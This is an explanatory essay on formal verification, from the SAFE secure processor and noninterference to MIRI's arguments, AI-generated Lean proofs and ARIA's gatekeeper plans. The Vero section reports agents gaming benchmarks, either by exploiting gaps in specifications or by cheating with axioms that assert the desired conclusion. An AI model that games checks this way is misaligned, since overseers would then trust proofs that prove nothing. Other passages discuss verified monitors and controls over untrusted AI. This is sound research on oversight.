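Most of the work on RockSalt went into modeling a processor that had not been designed with proofs in mind. The SAFE team designed its own processor, operating system and languages. DeHon and colleagues argued that decades-old decisions embedded in hardware and software made security harder to achieve. Hardware had also become cheap enough to devote some of it to security. A team that has to prove things about its design also has a reason to keep it simple. SAFE, for example, did without virtual memory, which had taken up much of the proof effort in seL4.

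Every word of memory in SAFE has a tag as large as a pointer, which can record the word's type, where it came from and who may read it. When the processor adds a secret salary to a public bonus, it searches a table called the rule cache for a rule matching the tags of both numbers, the instruction and the program counter (which holds the current position in the program). The rule determines whether the addition may go ahead and tags the sum as secret. If the cache has no matching rule, software works one out from the security policy and stores it there. The check takes no extra time when the rule is already in the cache.

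Tagging only data does not prevent every leak. Suppose a program sets x to 1 if a secret bit is 1, and to 0 otherwise. The program never copies the bit, but anyone who reads x learns what the bit is. SAFE therefore tags the program counter as secret when the program branches on a secret, and this tag carries over to x.

The goal of such information-flow control is a property called noninterference. If a program runs twice with the same public inputs but different secret ones, its public outputs must be the same. A program that reports "100 records, 42 of them secret" violates this, because the count depends on secret data. Useful programs have to release some information of this kind, so SAFE lets authorized code remove a secret tag. Reviewers can then concentrate on the places where this happens.

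Noninterference in SAFE does not cover timing either. DeHon and colleagues called it "dangerously misleading" to think that hostile code can safely handle secrets as long as the secrets' tags keep them from being output. SAFE therefore also checks whether code may read a secret.

*Semantically Aware Foundation Environment (SAFE) for Clean-Slate Design* (Reubenstein, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2016), the project's final report, describes a demonstration with a deliberately insecure program for firing rockets. An overlong username exceeded the bounds that SAFE's hardware keeps for every pointer, and only the thread handling it crashed. An SQL injection could mark a target as approved, but the firing routine also required the commander's signature, which the attacker could not supply. The programmers had to get only three things right: the secret tags on the passwords, the release of signatures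 after a valid login and the check before firing.

### What the SAFE team proved

Pierce told Muehlhauser that the team settled for proofs about models because the operating system's code was too large and changed too fast. The proof he found most interesting shows that the rule cache and the software that fills it together preserve noninterference on a simplified version of the hardware.

Noninterference also suits the random tests the team ran on larger parts of the system, because a test can run a program twice with different secrets and compare the public outputs.

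The proofs were about models, so they would all still hold if a programmer made a mistake in the real code. The final report lists this among the project's lessons and notes that no tool could translate the verified models into SAFE's own programming languages.

When Muehlhauser asked for betting odds, Pierce offered an informal scale instead, with 1 for a well-engineered, road-tested system without verification and 8 for a fully verified operating system. A finished, polished SAFE would get "maybe a 4", but in 2014 it was still an incomplete prototype. The scores were gut feelings without a unit, so a 4 does not mean a quarter as many break-ins. Still, they suggest that Pierce expected proofs about the core and random tests of the rest to bring a good part of the benefit of full verification.

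The scale stopped at 8 because every proof rests on assumptions. For example, Pierce said the hardware might not behave correctly if the attacker has physical access to the processor and a hair dryer. To score above 8, a system would also have to limit the damage when an assumption fails.

### What became of SAFE

The project ended in September 2015 with a working prototype on a reprogrammable chip. The prototype had no keyboard or mouse drivers, and existing software was not easily compatible with it. Reubenstein and colleagues found it hard to design everything at once, because the hardware and language teams had to wait for each other. Pierce still thought security was "extremely difficult to retrofit". Most of the colleagues he polled agreed, though a few named the web server Apache and SELinux, an access-control extension for Linux, as possible exceptions.

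SAFE's tagging hardware had more success once the team gave up the clean-slate design. They added the hardware, renamed PUMP, to a conventional processor, where it could enforce security policies on unmodified C programs. In 2015 Pierce and others extended the proofs about models to more policies, including memory safety and separating a program into compartments. BAE Systems, the defense company that led the project, kept working on a more modest platform that would stop buffer overflows and code injection.

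### Dangers missing from the specification

Muehlhauser's question about attacks that the specification leaves out applies to all three systems. Pierce agreed that a proof does not rule them out, but said he would still bet "quite a bit of money" on the verified system. Writing a specification forces someone to think carefully about at least some of the dangers. Trying to prove that the program meets it exposes mistakes in the specification, which needs debugging as much as the program does.

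The proof exposed the wrong bit in RockSalt's MOV instruction because the error contradicted something else the team was trying to prove. The size limit missing from CompCert's PowerPC model contradicted nothing, so the proof succeeded without it. Proofs seem much better at exposing errors that cause a contradiction than at exposing omissions, which are what the objection is about.

Verification can still add a lot, because an unverified system is open to ordinary bugs as well as the same unforeseen attacks. How much a proof adds depends on how many attacks use ordinary bugs. Memory errors alone are involved in most reported vulnerabilities in systems such as Chrome, and specifying memory safety is a familiar task.

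For the remaining dangers, Pierce relied on limiting the damage. The SAFE team tried to minimize the code with full control of the machine and to divide the rest of the operating system into compartments with few privileges. An attacker who found an unforeseen way into one compartment would not control the others. When Pierce spoke to Muehlhauser, the team had not yet shown that the whole operating system could work this way.

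## What formal verification could offer for advanced AI

Morrisett's remarks on security are about ordinary software. The arguments for applying formal verification to advanced AI come from others, including MIRI, which interviewed him.

### MIRI's case for proofs

In October 2013, Muehlhauser explained MIRI's position in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He began with Michael Rabin's 1979 proof that an attacker could invert Rabin's encryption system only by factoring a very large number. Cryptographers came to call such systems "provably secure", but Muehlhauser thought the phrase misleading. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The formal definition of an attack can also omit some real attacks. Soon after Rabin's proof, Ron Rivest pointed out that the system becomes much easier to break if the attacker can trick a user into decrypting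 a message of the attacker's choice. The proof itself may also be wrong. A 2007 signature scheme came with a four-page proof, but two years later other researchers showed that they could easily break the scheme.

A proof assistant catches most errors in proofs, but it cannot detect omissions in the specification. Muehlhauser expected this problem to be much worse for AI. MIRI wanted advanced AI to have a property it then called "friendliness", meaning roughly that the AI's goals are good for people. Muehlhauser wrote that specifying friendliness takes a lot of philosophy, and that "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy". He still thought proofs were necessary, because he believed an AI that its makers had proved correct might work, while one without a proof "definitely won't work".

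The best support for that strong claim is in a footnote, which quotes a 2005 message by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, about AI that improves itself. Suppose an AI rewrites its own code 1,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of damaging its goals. The chance that the goals survive every rewrite is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Yudkowsky argued that proofs do not decay this way. If the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. A mistake in the specification would still affect every rewrite, but the risk would not grow with each one. This is a good reason to want proofs for repeated self-modification, though it does not show that every unproved system fails.

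Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI. In another footnote, he suggested that early advanced AIs might consist of layers, with only the top control layer designed to be verified. In a robot, for example, the lower layers might recognize objects and plan movements, while the top layer approves or rejects those plans. A proof could show that the top layer never approves a plan labeled dangerous, but not that the lower layers label plans correctly.

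In a 2014 MIRI interview, Muehlhauser asked Gerwin Klein, who had led the seL4 proof, whether anyone was likely to verify a program of that size, about 10,000 lines of C, if its designers had not planned for it. Klein said that this would cost far more and was not even desirable, because a team that finds a serious problem during such "post-mortem verification" may no longer be able to change the design. Planning ahead had helped with seL4. His team first proved that the C code matched a simpler description of the kernel, then used the description alone to prove that the kernel protects data from unauthorized changes. The second proof cost a twentieth as much as the first.

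Klein described an arrangement for autonomous vehicles much like Muehlhauser's top layer. A complex controller flies an aircraft while a simple one, which engineers can verify, checks only that the aircraft stays within safe limits. If the aircraft leaves those limits, the simple controller takes over and flies it home or lands it. But Klein said that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe".

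How far these ideas apply to current AI depends on what one tries to verify: the conventional software and hardware around a model, the code a model writes, or the behavior of the trained model itself. Whether a program meets the specification "this program never writes outside its buffer" depends only on the machine's state. If the buffer occupies addresses 1000 to 1007, a write to any other address breaks the rule. Whether an assistant meets the specification "this assistant never harms its user" also depends on facts outside the machine. The usual dose of a painkiller is good advice for most users but dangerous for one with liver disease who hasn't mentioned it, even though the assistant gives both the same answer.

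### The software and hardware around a model

A trained language model is mostly a very large set of numbers called weights. Conventional programs load the weights, pass on users' requests and carry out the actions the model chooses. A bug in these programs could let a thief copy the weights or let the model use tools that its operators meant to withhold. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* quotes a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI as saying "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot", referring to a standard program for logging in to remote machines.

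Specifications for such software can be exact. Signal Shot, a project to verify the messaging app Signal, is a joint effort of Signal, the physicist Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the developers of Lean, according to slides from Lean FRO (2026). Tegmark gives an example from a cryptographic library that stores each large number as five 64-bit words. The code is optimized for speed, and it is hard to see by reading it whether it is right. But if value(a) is the number that the five words of a stand for, the specification for multiplication fits on one line:

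value(mul(a, b)) ≡ value(a) × value(b) (mod 2²⁵⁵ − 19).

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar work on the cryptographic library used by Windows and Azure. Programmers write new algorithms for the library in safe Rust and then verify them in Lean.

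Most software lacks the kind of published standard that usually defines correct behavior in cryptography, so Anthropic and the verification company Theorem chose a property that, like type safety, can be specified once for every program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs random inputs. The proofs show that the tested code exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The work, described in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

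The guarantee is narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it covers 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A library that never crashed but always returned the wrong answer would pass. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made verification mainstream but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified".

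Still, this is the post-mortem verification that Klein thought unlikely in 2014, done on ordinary libraries whose developers had not planned for proofs. He had allowed that better techniques might change the economics in five to ten years, an estimate that was only slightly early. His other objection is stronger for properties deeper than not crashing, because a programmer can fix an overrun in finished code with a few lines, but a flawed design may require a rewrite.

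AI hardware changes often, which makes software for it harder to verify. Slides by de Moura, Lean's creator, describe a CompCert-style compiler for Amazon's Trainium AI chip, with about 200,000 lines of Lean. The chip's instruction set changes several times a week, whereas the RockSalt team could copy a stable one from Intel's manual. A proof that covers the whole path from source program to machine code remains a long-term goal. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a more restrictive approach. Its data center design has few features, fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, and uses formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance.

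The restrictions matter because a proof about code does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk. A proof that Signal's code follows its protocol also does not guarantee that the underlying mathematical problems are hard, which was Muehlhauser's point about Rabin. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* compares security as a whole to Swiss cheese because it still has holes even if one module is verified.

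### Code that a model writes

Running AI-written code is like running a stranger's program, which is the situation Morrisett wanted proof-carrying code for. The drawback of proof-carrying code was that someone had to produce a difficult proof. Models can now do much of that work, and Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it suits them unusually well. If a model makes up a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

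Success rates on short programs are high. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of 782 programs, or 92.7%, on a standard test for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* reported proofs of every theorem in a benchmark of Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. In mathematics, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates with proofs checked in Lean. According to Lean FRO, a larger proof, about the part of the Move language's tools that checks how programs use references, took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it.

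Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, requiring them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications in 90 minutes per project but completed only 27 projects. Agents rarely failed on specifications they could prove directly, but the other agents failed about half the time on those that needed a chain of four or more intermediate results. The results date from August 2026, and later models may well do better. The VeriContest run already used newer models, and cheap models completed some of its hardest proofs.

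One of Vero's examples, a small bank, shows what a specification can miss. The specification requires a newly created account to have a balance of zero. Taken alone, this rule allows a program that also erases every other account, because it covers only the new one. Another rule has to require that the other balances stay the same. Ye and colleagues therefore gave each function several specifications.

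Agents also exploited gaps in the specifications. In five cases, they replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one, which was still correct because no specification limited its running time. The grader also rejected some proofs for cheating, which accounted for 14% of the specifications that the best agent failed to prove. One way to cheat is to add the desired conclusion as an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof. Kleppmann's argument therefore holds only if someone also checks what the agent assumed and what it proved.

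The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A version in Lean that lets a, b and c be any natural number is false, because Lean counts 0 as natural and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement but will reject every proof of it, which exposes the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended has a valid proof, so Lean does not expose the mistake. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

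Reading the statement can be a large job. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Someone who wants to know exactly what it proved must read about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the theorem's infinite families. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that the system had proved it.

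Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that two specifications conflicted, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. An independent audit, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), also found errors in two earlier benchmarks. Of the entries the audit had confirmed as correct, the best system solved all 32 in one benchmark and 159 of 183 in the other. A contradiction shows up during a proof, as the wrong bit in RockSalt's model did, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell whether a specification is complete.

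The scarce skill is therefore becoming writing specifications rather than proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a program at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions. The program funds tools to help people write and audit them. The VeriContest team does not yet know how well its results will carry over to customers' code, for which it has to write specifications from scratch.

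### The behavior of the trained model

Proofs about trained networks work best when the network controls something simple. For example, suppose a network runs the pump for a water tank six meters high. Each minute the tank loses a tenth of its water, and the pump can add at most half a meter. If the level x is at most 5 meters, the next level is at most 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5 meters. A tank that starts at or below 5 meters therefore never overflows, whatever the network does. Engineers call a function such as x − 5 a barrier function because it starts at zero or less, never becomes positive as the system runs, and is positive in every unsafe state. Proofs of type safety use the same induction.

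With a stronger pump, safety depends on the network, so someone has to prove that it never adds more than 5 − 0.9x meters at any level x up to 5. That is feasible for one tank, but Ammann thinks a direct proof may be out of reach for a network that balances a power grid. ARIA's program is pursuing neural certificates, in which AI searches for something like the barrier function and a small, trusted program checks it. Either way, the proof depends on the model of the tank being accurate. If the drain clogs, the tank no longer loses a tenth of its water and can overflow.

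Nobody can yet write down the unsafe states for a chatbot. In MIRI's interview *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, the formal methods specialist said that researchers could formalize what they can measure or describe as a function of the system, but not ethics, feelings or human behavior. Muehlhauser asked him what one could prove about a self-driving car to gain confidence that it would never injure a pedestrian. Vassev suggested rules for particular situations, such as slowing to 20 miles an hour near a school, but a car could obey every such rule and still hit someone who steps out from behind a truck.

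Some narrower rules for an assistant are precise, such as never making a payment the user has not confirmed. A small program between the model and the bank can enforce this rule by refusing unconfirmed payments, and programmers can verify that program without proving anything about the model. Klein recommended the same approach for protecting a log file, with a simple filter in front of a complicated file system. This approach works whenever a program can check the rule on each action, but it does not help when the harm of a sentence depends on who reads it.

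### Can proofs cover the physical world?

In 2023 Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. In 2024 ARIA's program set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", systems that check such guarantees before the AI acts. The program's specifications need not demand certainty; for example, a specification might limit how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing.

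The main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that physics, chemistry and biology do not come with complete sets of symbolic rules from which to prove such things. Omohundro replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give a complete theory of everyday matter, and that engineers already work with formal models derived from tested science. Other critics answered that knowing the laws does not mean being able to calculate with them. Nobody predicts from particle physics alone how water freezes under pressure. Engineers fill the gaps with measurements and generous safety margins.

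Even with complete laws, someone would still have to decide what to prove. One critic asked how anyone would prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Proving that a program harms nothing else requires knowledge of everything it might affect, while proving that it resists attack requires knowledge of the program itself. Advocates have proposed, among other examples, DNA synthesizers that provably refuse to make certain pathogens. A proof is realistic for a fixed list of sequences, because checking the list only involves comparing strings, but whether an unlisted sequence is dangerous is a biological question.

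Omohundro responded by narrowing the goal to protecting infrastructure against AI attacks, rather than proving that a humanlike mind always acts safely. He also wanted systems to be designed so that people can verify them. An untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof, and a trusted checker would accept or reject it. Verified chips could stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. This position is much stronger because it relies mainly on exact specifications for hardware and software. But it protects less, since an AI could still act through people or machines outside the verified system. Omohundro expected the greatest risk during the transition, before the protections are in place.

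ARIA has moved in a similar direction. In the May 2026 version of the plan, Ammann writes that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program shifted £18 million from training AI models to verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

MIRI has moved further from formal methods. After 2014 it concentrated on theoretical questions about reasoning and goals. One, which Muehlhauser had put to Klein, was how a formal system could hold consistent degrees of belief about statements it has not yet proved. MIRI researchers published an answer, logical induction, in 2016. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. It now seeks an international agreement to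 halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that companies grow modern AIs through training instead of building them piece by piece. An AI made that way lacks the hand-built top layer that Muehlhauser had hoped to verify.
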